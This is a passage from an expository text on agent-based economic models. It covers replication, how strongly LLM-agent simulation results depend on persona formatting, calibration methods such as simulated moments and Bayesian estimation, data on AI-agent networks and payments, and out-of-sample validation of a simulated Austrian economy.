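If small choices matter this much, other researchers need to be able to rebuild a model and check whether they get the same result. Rerunning the original code is easy, but it repeats any mistakes the code contains. A harder test is to write a new program from the published description. In 2007 Uri Wilensky and William Rand observed that most agent-based models, apart from a few classics, had never been replicated by anyone other than their original developers.

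Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen had tried a related exercise in 1996, which they called aligning or "docking" two models. Axelrod had built a model of how culture spreads. Its agents sit on a grid, interact more with neighbours who resemble them, and grow more alike when they do. Epstein and Axtell had built Sugarscape, a much richer model in which agents search a landscape for food, trade with each other, fight, and pass on culture. The four modified Sugarscape to see whether it could reproduce Axelrod's results.

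They first had to decide what counts as the same result. Numerical identity means that both programs print exactly the same numbers, which can't be expected when they make different random draws. Distributional equivalence means that, over many runs, statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart. Relational equivalence is weaker and requires only that both programs show the same relationships, for example that having more possible traits leaves more separate cultures at the end.

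The programs differed in details such as timing. Axelrod's picked an agent at random for each event, so one agent could act twice before another had acted at all, whereas Sugarscape gave every agent one turn per round. The group aligned the models and recommended the practice to others, but it had an unusual advantage because the people who wrote both programs took part.

Someone who works from a journal article has only its description of the model. In 2006 a group of ecologists led by Volker Grimm proposed a standard format for these descriptions, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). The overview covers the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, and the schedule of events. The design concepts cover general features of the model, such as what agents can sense and whether they learn. The details cover starting conditions, input data and every rule, fully enough for a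 stranger to program them.

An ODD description of Mark I would state that the bank lends before firms pay wages. The standard makes such arbitrary choices visible, but someone still has to change the order and rerun the model to find out whether the tipping point survives.

### What a language model settles and what it leaves open

Researchers have less of this freedom when they use a language model as the agent. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer fixed in training, so a researcher who rents access to the model can't adjust them until simulated unemployment looks right. The researcher also doesn't have to pick a decision rule from Sims's wilderness, because the model comes with one.

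The researcher is still free to choose everything around the model. The researcher writes the prompt, the text the model receives, which usually includes a persona describing who the agent is and what its goals are. The researcher also decides how much of the past to show the agent and in what form, which tools it can use, and how random its replies are.

These choices are harder to explore than Mark I's parameters. A modeller can set γ to 2%, 5% and 10% and be fairly confident about what happens in between. The different ways of telling an agent to be a careful shopkeeper don't lie on a scale, so testing a few of them reveals little about the others.

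*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter. In October, the same four researchers extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), comparing more settings and correcting their statistics for the number of tests.

### A persona in prose, as a list and as a table

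Their first experiment is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In one version, a language model plays against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In the other version, two copies of a model play each other with matching instructions. The researchers ran each condition 30 times with different seeds, on four models released in 2025.

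The agent's persona is a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% of the time with the list. The follow-up by Ye and colleagues has the full comparison, here as changes in cooperation in percentage points when a model plays its copy:

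| Model | Prose to list | Prose to table | List to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The first paper reports almost the same figures for changing prose to a bulleted list, with 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 for DeepSeek. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have had little reason to worry about the list format.

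The three personas differ slightly in wording. "Staying competitive" appears in passing in the prose, while "Stay strategic and competitive" has its own line in the list. This difference could explain Gemini's behaviour, since the list and table share that line and produce almost the same level of cooperation. It can't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because cooperation differs by 74 points between the list and the table even though they contain the same four instructions, apart from labels such as "Goal" and "Style".

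The program also records a defection if it can't read a model's reply after one retry, so a persona format that produced more garbled replies would make the agents look less cooperative than they are. This is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because the agents must answer in the same form whatever the persona's format.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and barely affected Claude's. Since cooperation can't exceed 100%, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time without the moral wording. Yet with the same prose persona, it cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona test. The likely reason is that the game's basic instructions also differed between the tests, which makes this an unintended example of the problem the researchers were studying.

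Ye and colleagues also varied how they presented the history of play to the agent, as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. This changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and Gemini's by up to 13.8, but Gemini's runs varied so much that 30 of them weren't enough to rule out chance. The researchers acknowledge that failing to detect an effect in 30 runs does not show that a simulation is robust.

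Testing one agent at a time would have understated the effect of changing from prose to a list. The change altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the four simple programs, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. A plausible reason is that once one copy defects, the other sees this in the history and can retaliate.

The change from prose to a table had the opposite pattern, with a difference of 59 points against the programs and 1 against the copy. When its opponent always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest possible gap, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have defected practically every time with the table and cooperated practically every time with the prose. Yet with the same table persona it cooperated almost throughout with its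 copy, which shows that interaction can hide a sensitivity as well as make it much larger.

### An echo chamber that depends on formatting

The second experiment simulates a social network where 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a short biography and a fixed opinion, and sees recent posts only from its direct contacts. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents are active and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. An echo chamber forms when agents interact mostly with others on their own side.

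Ye and colleagues first varied the starting network. On the one that clustered like-minded agents least, 46% of GPT-5.2 agents' interactions stayed within their own camp, and with slightly more clustering, 54% did. They then varied which agents held the best-connected positions, and the figure ranged from 69% to 76%, although these networks had initial clustering in the same range as the one that gave 54%. Some other difference between the two sets of networks therefore seems to have changed the result by about 15 points or more, which is more than the deliberate changes did.

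The results of an echo chamber study should depend on the network, since real networks differ in how like-minded people cluster, but they should not depend on the layout of the agents' profiles. In their follow-up, Ye and colleagues rewrote each agent's profile from a bulleted list into prose and measured stance assortativity, which is 0 when agents mix at random and 1 when they interact only with their own camp. For GPT-5.2, the rewrite lowered assortativity by 0.194. In the first paper, going from the least to the most clustered starting network had raised it by only 0.145. The two papers' setups may not match exactly, but the layout of the profiles appears to have mattered at least as much as who was connected to whom.

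GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action under both layouts 99.7% of the time, so a researcher who only counted posts and replies would have missed the effect. The layout changed whom the agents replied to or reposted, and the share of interactions that crossed camps rose by about 5 percentage points. For Claude and DeepSeek, the change in assortativity was too small to distinguish from chance.

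The two papers' results for GPT-5.2 also differ. In the first, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. The follow-up found the reverse. The choice of statistical test can't fully explain this, because the estimated effect of the longer feed on assortativity fell from 0.030 in the first paper to 0.001 in the second. The first result may have been partly due to chance, which is more likely when researchers run many tests without correcting for their number. Or something else may have differed, such as the networks or the hosted model.

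Checking all such choices would take a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of choice that a robustness audit (a systematic check of whether a result survives reasonable changes to the design) might cover. With just two options for each, there are 8,192 versions of the simulation. An echo-chamber run needs about 450 decisions, so running every version 30 times would take about 110 million. The researchers don't expect any study to do this, and suggest starting with the choices that bear most directly on the study's claim.

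### When the model is closed or retired

Axtell and Farmer could assume that the same starting state and seed always give the same run. That no longer holds when a language model on a company's servers makes the agents' decisions. A seed controls the parts that the researcher programmed, such as which agents are active in a round. The model's replies also involve chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

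Retired models are another problem. Once OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.2, nobody outside the company will be able to check whether bullet points make it defect. Traditional models don't have this weakness because they can be rebuilt from a written description. If every copy of Axelrod's program had vanished, a competent programmer could have recreated it from a few pages of rules. For a closed language model, an ODD description can record the name, settings, date and full prompt, but not the decision rule, which is the part that matters most.

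Open-weight models largely solve the problem of withdrawal, because anyone can download the files, keep them, and rerun a simulation years later. But they help only if researchers keep using the same version. Ye and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma on DeepSeek V3.2 but the follow-up's echo chamber on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so their DeepSeek results for the two experiments come from different agents. Researchers who study the agents that companies deploy may also have to use a closed model.

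Saved records are the best substitute for a model that is no longer available. The program Ye and colleagues used stores every prompt and raw reply. Other researchers can use these records to recheck the analysis or count the garbled replies, but not to find out how the model would have answered a different prompt.

### When the sensitivity is itself a finding

A researcher who studies deployed AI agents might reply that the sensitivity is a finding about the agent, not a flaw in the simulation. If GPT-5.2 defects when its instructions come as a list, then a company that writes its instructions that way may get an agent that defects.

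Ye and colleagues study simulated people, for whom the reply fails because a person's cooperativeness doesn't depend on whether someone else wrote their biography in bullet points. They distinguish choices that correspond to something in the situation being modelled from choices that don't. If a result changes with the clustering of a network, the researcher learns where the claim applies, but if it changes with the layout of a persona, the claim depends on how the researcher built the simulation. Which kind a choice belongs to depends on the claim, however. In a study of deployed agents, prompt layout belongs with network clustering because it is a real feature of those agents.

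The reply holds only if the simulated agent resembles the deployed one. A real business agent may have pages of instructions and a set of tools, and a format effect found with a two-sentence persona may not be as large there. The variation must also be of a kind that occurs in practice. Agents from different companies would often have different formats, but both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment always had the same one, so the results don't show what happens when a prose agent plays a list agent.

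The sensitivity must also come from the agent rather than the simulation program. If cooperation fell because the program counts unreadable replies as defections, we would learn nothing about a market that handles them differently. The same is true if the result depends on a two-round memory or the order in which the program calls the agents, unless the deployed system shares those features.

Even then, the researcher can report only that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate between 23% and 98% of the time, depending on the layout of their instructions. Predicting a market would require knowing how common each layout is. If half of all pairs used prose and half used lists, average cooperation would be about 61%, though neither kind of pair cooperates at that rate. Someone looking for dangers may not need to know how common each layout is, because it is already useful to know that an ordinary-looking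 prompt can stop the agents from cooperating.

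## Calibrating a model to data

The simplest way to calibrate a parameter is to measure it. For example, a modeller can take the ages of homeowners from official statistics. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues, 2021) lists other sources, including surveys, phone records and wearable sensors. But most models also have parameters that surveys don't measure, such as γ in Mark I, which caps how much a firm can raise production in one quarter. The modeller has to choose these by running the model and comparing its output with data.

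### Indirect calibration

Indirect calibration is the most widely used way to calibrate an agent-based model to data, according to *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017). Modellers start by choosing the stylised facts to explain, such as the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to fall when vacancies rise. They then write rules for workers and firms that stay close to what surveys and experiments show about their behaviour.

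The next step takes most of the computing time. For each combination of parameter values, the modeller runs the model many times with different seeds and measures the slope of the Beveridge curve in each run. The modeller keeps a combination only if the slope in the real data could plausibly have come from the distribution of simulated slopes. Finally, the modeller studies the remaining combinations to learn what produces the curve, or to find a new prediction to check against data, such as more volatile growth where the curve is steeper.

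In their 2006 survey, Fagiolo and colleagues also asked what it means to compare the parameter values that fit the data. Suppose the model reproduces the curve whenever a parameter for union strength lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and growth falls as the parameter rises within that range. The range only expresses the modeller's uncertainty about how strong unions are, so this pattern may not predict what happens when unions become stronger. Strengthening them halfway through an economy's history may not have the same effect as starting with strong ones.

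Modelling an AI economy is difficult from the start because such an economy has no stylised facts yet. Writing realistic rules for the agents is easier than usual, though, because the modeller can test the agents directly.

### The Werker-Brenner procedure

In 2004, Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner proposed a procedure that makes greater use of the model versions that survive comparison with the data. The modeller first uses existing evidence to set a range for each parameter and starting condition, leaving the range wide where the evidence is poor. The modeller then runs every version of the model, calculates how often each one's simulated histories are compatible with the real data, and keeps only the most likely versions.

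The last step is to find what the remaining versions have in common. If a rapid rise in house prices leads to bank failures in all of them, Werker and Brenner expect the same in the real economy, even though nobody knows which version is correct. If the versions give different results, the modeller looks for the factor that causes the difference.

The weakness of this step is that the versions may agree because they share a mistake, such as Mark I's single bank. Werker and Brenner therefore require that the model contain no crucial false premise, but the procedure can't test this. The procedure also needs a lot of good data, because the modeller uses data first to set the ranges and then to judge the output.

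Because so little is known about AI economies, it makes sense to try wide ranges of parameter values. But without output data to compare against, the modeller can rule out few versions of the model, and the versions that remain may be so many and so varied that they have little in common.

### History-friendly models

Franco Malerba and colleagues took a different approach in 1999 with a "history-friendly" model of the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers. In this approach, the modeller uses the history of one industry, including case studies and even anecdotes, to decide which firms exist, how they make decisions and how they start out. The modeller then looks for settings that make the simulated history resemble the real one, and afterwards varies them to see whether events could have turned out differently.

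Fagiolo and colleagues point out that the model of the computer industry mostly captures the history of IBM and greatly simplifies its customers. They also consider matching a single history a weak test. If only 3 runs in 100 produce a dominant firm like IBM, a modeller who presents one of those three has shown that the model can produce such a firm, but not that it usually does. Many different settings could also produce the same history. Borrowing a colleague's analogy, they say economists should try to explain how leaves fall in general, not the path of one particular leaf.

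A history-friendly model of AI would currently have to rely on data from a few years and a few large developers. It would also describe companies that sell AI systems to people rather than AI systems that trade with each other.

### The method of simulated moments

Statistical methods replace the modeller's judgement of whether a simulation resembles the data with a number. The most established is the method of simulated moments. A moment here is a statistic that summarises the data, such as an average, a variance or the correlation between one quarter and the next. The method is to

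choose θ to minimise (m_data − m_sim(θ))ᵀ W (m_data − m_sim(θ))

θ stands for the full list of parameter values. m_data is a column of moments from the real data, and m_sim(θ) is a column of the same moments from the simulation with parameters θ, usually averaged over many runs. Subtracting one from the other gives a column of gaps. W is a square table of weights that determines how much each gap counts, and the ᵀ turns the first column of gaps into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. If W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that number is the sum of the squared gaps.

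Suppose a modeller wants to match two moments and has two candidate settings:

| | Average unemployment (%) | Volatility of growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 6 | 1.0 |
| Setting 1 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Setting 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, setting 1 scores 1² = 1 and setting 2 scores 0.5² = 0.25, so setting 2 is better. If the data determine volatility much more precisely than average unemployment, the modeller might give volatility 16 times the weight. Setting 2 then scores 16 × 0.25 = 4 while setting 1 still scores 1, so setting 1 is better.

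Modellers usually give more weight to the precise moments, and they use the other entries in W to avoid counting the same information twice when two moments move together. They still have to choose which moments to match, a choice that Platt (2019) calls "entirely arbitrary" in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*. A model calibrated only to the two moments in the table could still produce recessions that last twenty years.

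Some newer methods compare patterns in the simulated and real series, so the modeler doesn't have to choose moments. The GSL-div cuts each series into short sequences and compares how often each sequence occurs in the two series. The Markov information criterion (MIC) uses the simulated data to estimate how likely each value is to follow the few before it, then scores how well those probabilities predict the real series.

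### Surrogates for expensive runs

Whatever the score measures, the modeller has to find the parameter values that minimise it. Without a formula for the score, they can't use calculus to work out which way to change each parameter, so they have to search for those values.

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. The modeller might run the simulation at 500 well-spread settings with 30 seeds each, which takes about four hours at one second per run, and then fit a function that predicts the score from the parameters. Evaluating this function takes almost no time, so a computer can search millions of settings for the lowest predicted score. The modeller then runs the simulation at that setting, adds the result to the earlier runs, refits the function and repeats.

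Researchers are still working on how to search for good settings. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines surrogates with genetic algorithms and particle swarms. Genetic algorithms make new settings by mixing and altering good ones, while particle swarms move many trial settings around together.

A surrogate works well if the output changes smoothly with the parameters, but near the tipping point in Mark I the output jumps from low unemployment to collapse. A smooth function fitted to settings on either side would predict moderate unemployment in between. This is a serious drawback for research on AI risk, which is often about finding tipping points. But researchers who use language models need surrogates more than most, because 15,000 runs of the 100-agent echo chamber that Ye and colleagues simulated would require almost seven million decisions from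 the language model.

### Bayesian estimation

The methods so far produce one best setting. Bayesian estimation produces a probability for every setting, using Bayes' theorem:

P(θ | X) ∝ P(X | θ) × P(θ)

X is the real data. P(θ), the prior, is how plausible the modeller considered θ before looking at the data. P(X | θ), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if θ were correct. Their product is proportional (∝) to P(θ | X), the posterior, which is how plausible θ is given the data. Suppose the modeller is comparing two settings that seemed equally plausible beforehand. If the data are three times as probable under the second, the posterior probabilities are 25% and 75%. The modeller can then try a policy under both settings and give the result from the second three times the weight.

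Agent-based models rarely have a formula for the likelihood. In 2017 Jakob Grazzini and colleagues estimated the likelihood by running the model at a given θ and fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of the simulated values. The height of the curve at each real observation indicates how probable that observation is at that θ, and multiplying the heights gives the estimated likelihood. An algorithm then moves through the possible values of θ, spending more time where the posterior is high.

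Multiplying the heights treats each observation as independent of the one before, which is false for most economic data. The order of the observations then has no effect, so the method can't use the correlation between quarters that would distinguish economies A and B in the earlier two-parameter example.

### Tests with a known answer

When a method fits a model badly to real data, the problem could be either the method or the model. Platt avoided this ambiguity by generating artificial data from models with known parameters and checking how closely each method could recover them. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true parameters, so zero is a perfect match. Platt ran each of the three methods other than Bayesian estimation with two search algorithms, and the table gives the better result for each.

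| Model | Parameters to recover | Bayesian | Simulated moments | GSL-div | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoregression | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Series with changing volatility | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Same series | 5 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random walk with a sudden break | 2 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Traders who switch strategies | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
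| Same traders | 4 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Bayesian estimation was the most reliable method, although its estimates weren't always the closest to the true values. The GSL-div came slightly closer on the random walk, but that was probably luck. Its score was nearly flat over a wide region that included the true values, and it missed by 0.79 with the other search algorithm.

The result for simulated moments on the random walk is more worrying. Both search algorithms found the same minimum, which put the volatility at 1 both before and after the break, when the true values were 0.1 and 0.2. Platt suggests that moments calculated over the whole series blur the two periods together. A modeller with real data would have had no warning of the error, because agreement between two searches is normally reassuring.

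Platt then tried the Bayesian method on a model of the UK housing market with about 100 parameters. It recovered four of them reasonably well. When Platt used it to estimate 19, the error was within 15% of the explored range for 11 of them and more than 35% for five. Guessing the middle of every range would get about six of the 19 within 15% if the true values were spread evenly. So the method extracted information from the data, but not enough to calibrate the model.

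Simulations with these estimates also matched the artificial data poorly. The true parameters would have matched it well, so the estimation errors didn't arise only because many settings fitted equally well. Part of the explanation may be that Platt used the posterior mean as the estimate. The posterior often had several peaks, and the mean can fall between them, at parameter values that fit poorly.

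The test was easier than real calibration because Platt fitted the same model that had produced the data, but harder than necessary because Platt used only one of the model's output series. Builders of AI-economy simulations could run the same kind of test before they have any real data. If a method can't recover the share of agents with a certain prompt from simulated prices, where the researcher knows the true share, it won't recover that share from real prices.

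### Identification in equilibrium models

Equilibrium modellers have identification problems too. Canova and Sala, in *Back to square one*, found that these problems were widespread in DSGE models that economists fit by matching impulse responses, the paths that variables follow after a shock. Different parameter values could imply the same responses, or responses so similar that the data could hardly separate them. This biased the estimates, made the usual significance tests unreliable and could lead economists to choose a false model.

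This can happen in the three-equation model. In the earlier example, the central bank's rule had a weight of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap. With weights of 2 and 1, the same cost shock has exactly the same effect on inflation, output and the interest rate. A bank with these weights reacts more strongly to inflation, but it also reacts more strongly to the fall in output, and the two differences cancel. An economist who has seen only cost shocks can't tell which rule the bank follows, however many years of data are available.

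The rules have different effects in other circumstances. Suppose a one-quarter spending boom that the bank doesn't anticipate adds one point to demand. Output rises by 0.61% under the first rule and by 0.45% under the second.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of calibrating a simulation of AI agents is that the researcher can create a situation that distinguishes between two hypotheses about an agent. For example, a researcher who wants to know how an AI pricing agent responds to a spending boom can present the agent with one, while an economist has to wait for a real boom. This doesn't help with the simulated people around the agent, whose parameters are as hard to identify as ever.

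### When history matters

If you repeatedly draw a ball at random from an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball, putting it back each time, the share of reds will be close to one half after thousands of draws. A second run will give the same result. The process is ergodic, so one long run is enough to learn its average behaviour.

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and after every draw the drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then contains two reds and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The share of reds settles down as the run goes on, but the process isn't ergodic, because the share settles at a different level in each run, with every level from 0 to 1 equally likely.

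The starting conditions also matter. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, half of all runs settle outside the range from 25% to 75% red. Fewer than 2% do when it starts with ten of each, because each early draw then changes the proportions less.

If the balls are customers and the colours are two equally good products, the urn models a market where people copy earlier buyers. An economist who sees that 80% of customers use the red product may wrongly conclude that it is better. A record of a million purchases wouldn't correct the mistake, because all the purchases belong to one history and so amount to a single data point about where such markets end up.

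If a real economy is like this, the modeller has to calibrate the model's starting point as well as its parameters. The 2017 survey by Fagiolo and colleagues lists three common solutions: make all agents identical, draw their initial states from a realistic distribution such as that of firm sizes, or copy those states from detailed data. With any of these, the modeller still has to decide how far back to begin, and the events that shaped the economy may have happened before anyone collected statistics.

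Modellers also have to choose how long to run a simulation. A single economy can pass through full employment, inflation and depression, so a modeller who compares a simulated depression with a real boom may reject a correct model. Many modellers run a simulation until it settles and then compare it with data, which assumes that the real economy has also settled. The 2017 survey's description of validation assumes that the modeller knows the real system is ergodic.

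Early luck could matter a lot in an AI economy, for instance if most businesses adopt whichever developer's agents their partners already use. Researchers can restart a small market with the same AI agents hundreds of times to see the range of outcomes, which economists couldn't do with the same group of people. But researchers would still have only one history of the economy outside that test market.

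### The bias towards what is already measured

Calibration also affects which models economists build. Fagiolo and colleagues describe its tendency as "strongly conservative", because modellers are tempted to leave out whatever they can't measure. Their example is the mental models that people use to make decisions. These are central to many agent-based models, but nobody can observe them, so modellers either drop them or fill them in with unreliable data.

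The available data also favor existing theories, because statistical offices collect the figures those theories need. Officials first compiled national figures on household consumption and business investment around the time Keynes's theory created a use for them. A new theory that needs different figures has to compete with older theories whose figures are already collected.

Most economic statistics today describe an economy that people run, where AI is something firms buy. This makes it easy to calibrate a model in which AI is a cheap substitute for some kinds of labour, but the statistics are much less useful for a model in which AI agents run firms, or one in which citizens lose political influence, since there is no official index of that influence.

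Labour's share of national income is a good test case. If a modeller keeps only the versions of a model that hold the share near 60% for a century, those versions may all contain some mechanism that pushes it back there. Calibration would then have ruled out the fall that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The modeller should check whether any of the versions allow the share to fall once AI can replace nearly all workers.

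### Fitting language models to people

Most recent work on calibrating language-model agents tries to make them behave more like humans. In *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025), a language model with a written persona plays a traveller whose choices should match those of a real person. A second language model compares the two sets of choices, writes down how the persona may have caused the errors, and revises the persona. *CityReal* (2026) adds short pieces of text to the prompts of groups of simulated city residents. It searches for additions that bring the whole population closer to real data, then copies them to other residents with similar personas.

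*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) corrects the simulator's output rather than its prompts. An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. The simulated users were consistently more active than the real users had been before the test, so the researchers fitted a curve to estimate real activity from simulated activity and applied it to the simulated test. This takes little effort, but it works only if the simulator makes the same kind of error during the test as before it.

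If a simulation still fits the data badly, better prompt wording might fix it, or the whole design might be wrong. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by measuring the best fit each design can achieve across its permitted configurations, then comparing successive designs. If even a design's best configuration fits badly, researchers know to change the design rather than the prompt.

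For a study of deployed AI agents, fitting them to data on people would be a mistake.

### Sampling deployed agents

A researcher can measure a deployed AI agent's behaviour directly by asking it the same pricing question a thousand times. The agent can start afresh each time, whereas a shopkeeper would remember the earlier answers. If the agent raises its price in 60% of the trials, the researcher knows the true rate to within about three percentage points, and can then change one fact about the market and repeat the trials.

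These measurements are only as accurate as the researcher's copy of the agent, and companies rarely publish their agents' instructions. An agent's behaviour can also depend on whom it meets, as GPT-5.2's did, so the researcher has to sample whole interactions as well as single decisions, and find out what mix of models and instructions businesses use. It is hard to find published simulations fitted to the observed behaviour of deployed AI agents, though the method seems feasible.

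Some populations of agents are now public, including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the network's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. A small minority did much of the posting, and short chains of contacts connected most agents. Human networks have both features, but so do many other networks. The content was much less familiar, with phrases such as "my human" in 9.4% of distinct messages.

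Over a longer period, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also found many of the statistical regularities of human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. But *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the Moltbook network lies at or near the extremes of the human range on several measures. Data on people are therefore a poor substitute for data on agents, even where the broad patterns look alike. Moltbook data have problems too, because people are also on the site and it is hard to verify which accounts are autonomous. Moltbook is also a discussion forum, so it provides little information about prices or employment.

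### Missing targets for the whole economy

Payments between AI agents would be a more useful target. Researchers have begun to count those made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services per request in digital currency. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 11.64 million x402 payments on one blockchain, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each on average.

It is hard to know what such a count measures. The companies that process the payments also cover the transaction fees, so anyone can send money back and forth between their own accounts at almost no cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) shows that some of the activity comes from operators doing much the same thing, and notes that the blockchain record doesn't identify who controls a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that the record doesn't distinguish x402 payments from other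 authorised transfers of the same kind. A simulation calibrated to the raw count could therefore reproduce artificial traffic.

The figures are also unstable. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that activity on one x402 payment system had fallen to 0.5% of its peak by August 2026. A simulation that matched the peak month would by then have overestimated activity by a factor of about 200.

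Better records would still describe an early stage, in which agents mostly spend small amounts of their owners' money. If agents later earn most of the income and buy mainly from each other, they could produce a very different economy even with the same parameters. Two simulations might fit the early data equally well even though only one predicts that change.

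## Validation and the forecasting record

Calibration finds the parameter values that best fit the data, but a model can still be wrong with those values. Economists can check its inputs and rules, compare its output with known data, or test its predictions against data not used to build it.

### Three tests of a model

To test the inputs of Mark I, a modeller could survey managers to see whether they cut prices when they have unsold goods and their prices are above average. Fagiolo and colleagues also list the program as something to check, because code can differ from the model its author meant to write. Even realistic rules can produce an unrealistic economy, because small errors can add up when thousands of agents interact, and the modeller may have left out something important, such as shadow banks.

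In 1974 Barbara Bergmann showed that a model of the US economy with workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank could fit national statistics from 1967 to 1970. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as the earliest known agent-based macroeconomic model built on real data. A modeller who already has the statistics can keep adjusting the model until it fits them, which weakens this kind of test.

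An out-of-sample forecast is the hardest test to pass by tuning. Suppose a modeller tries 1,000 unrelated settings of a model that predicts no better than a coin toss, looking for one that matches whether growth rose or fell in each of ten quarters. Each setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is a 62% chance that at least one does. That setting would then get only about five of the next ten quarters right.

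This protection is lost if the modeller checks a forecast against the new data, changes a rule and checks again, because the model is then being tuned to the new data as well. Most published tests are also retrospective. The researcher gives the model only the data up to 2010, say, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. The later data can't have influenced the parameters, but the researcher lived through those years and may have designed the model with them in mind.

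A model can produce realistic output or accurate forecasts without representing the process it is meant to explain. Barnsley's fern, an image generated by repeatedly applying a few geometric rules, looks like a real fern, but real ferns do not grow by those rules. A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), can predict each quarter's economic growth from the previous quarter's. It often forecasts well even though it contains no households or firms, and it is a useful minimum standard for any model used for prediction.

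### A simulated Austria

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated the whole Austrian economy, with an agent for every person and firm. They describe their model as the first agent-based model that can compete with standard models in out-of-sample forecasts of the main economic aggregates.

The model has 64 industries, and an input-output table records what each buys from the others. Most parameters come directly from official statistics, accounting identities or the law, which sets unemployment benefits at 55% of net income. This leaves little room for tuning. The modellers chose an AR(1) equation for agents' expectations, which the agents re-estimate as the simulation runs.

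They set the model to match the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters from early 2010 to late 2019. From each starting point, they ran it 500 times, up to 12 quarters ahead, and averaged the results. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

Four other models served as benchmarks for the agent-based model: an AR(1), a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area in which prices and wages adjust slowly, a vector autoregression (VAR) and a vector error correction model (VECM). The VAR predicts eight variables, including GDP, exports and interest rates, from the previous quarter's values of all eight. The VECM adds long-run relationships between variables, so when two of them drift apart, it predicts that they will move back together.

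The researchers report errors as percentage gains or losses against the VAR or the AR(1). Converted back, the errors for GDP are approximately as follows, in per cent of GDP:

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.96 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

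Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error is 49% smaller than the VAR's, but the VAR's error is twice the AR(1)'s, so the agent-based model does no better than the AR(1). The VECM, a purely statistical model, has the smallest errors at every horizon in the table.

Even the 49% gain could be due to chance. The ten-year test period contains 28 three-year forecasts, but most of them overlap, and only three can fit without overlapping. The agent-based model differed from the VAR at the 5% significance level in 5 of the 40 comparisons across eight variables and five horizons, and three of those five were for the interest rate.

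How the agent-based model compares with the DSGE model depends on the variable. The DSGE model's interest-rate errors were about two and a half to three times as large as the AR(1)'s, while the agent-based model roughly matched the AR(1). For household consumption three years ahead, the DSGE model reduced the AR(1)'s error by 49% and the agent-based model by 20%, but neither gain was significant.

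"Can compete" is therefore a fair description, but the test doesn't show that simulating millions of agents improves GDP forecasts. The better argument for the Austrian model is that it also forecasts individual industries, which an equation for total GDP cannot do. Poledna and colleagues used this detail to study the effects of the Covid-19 lockdown.

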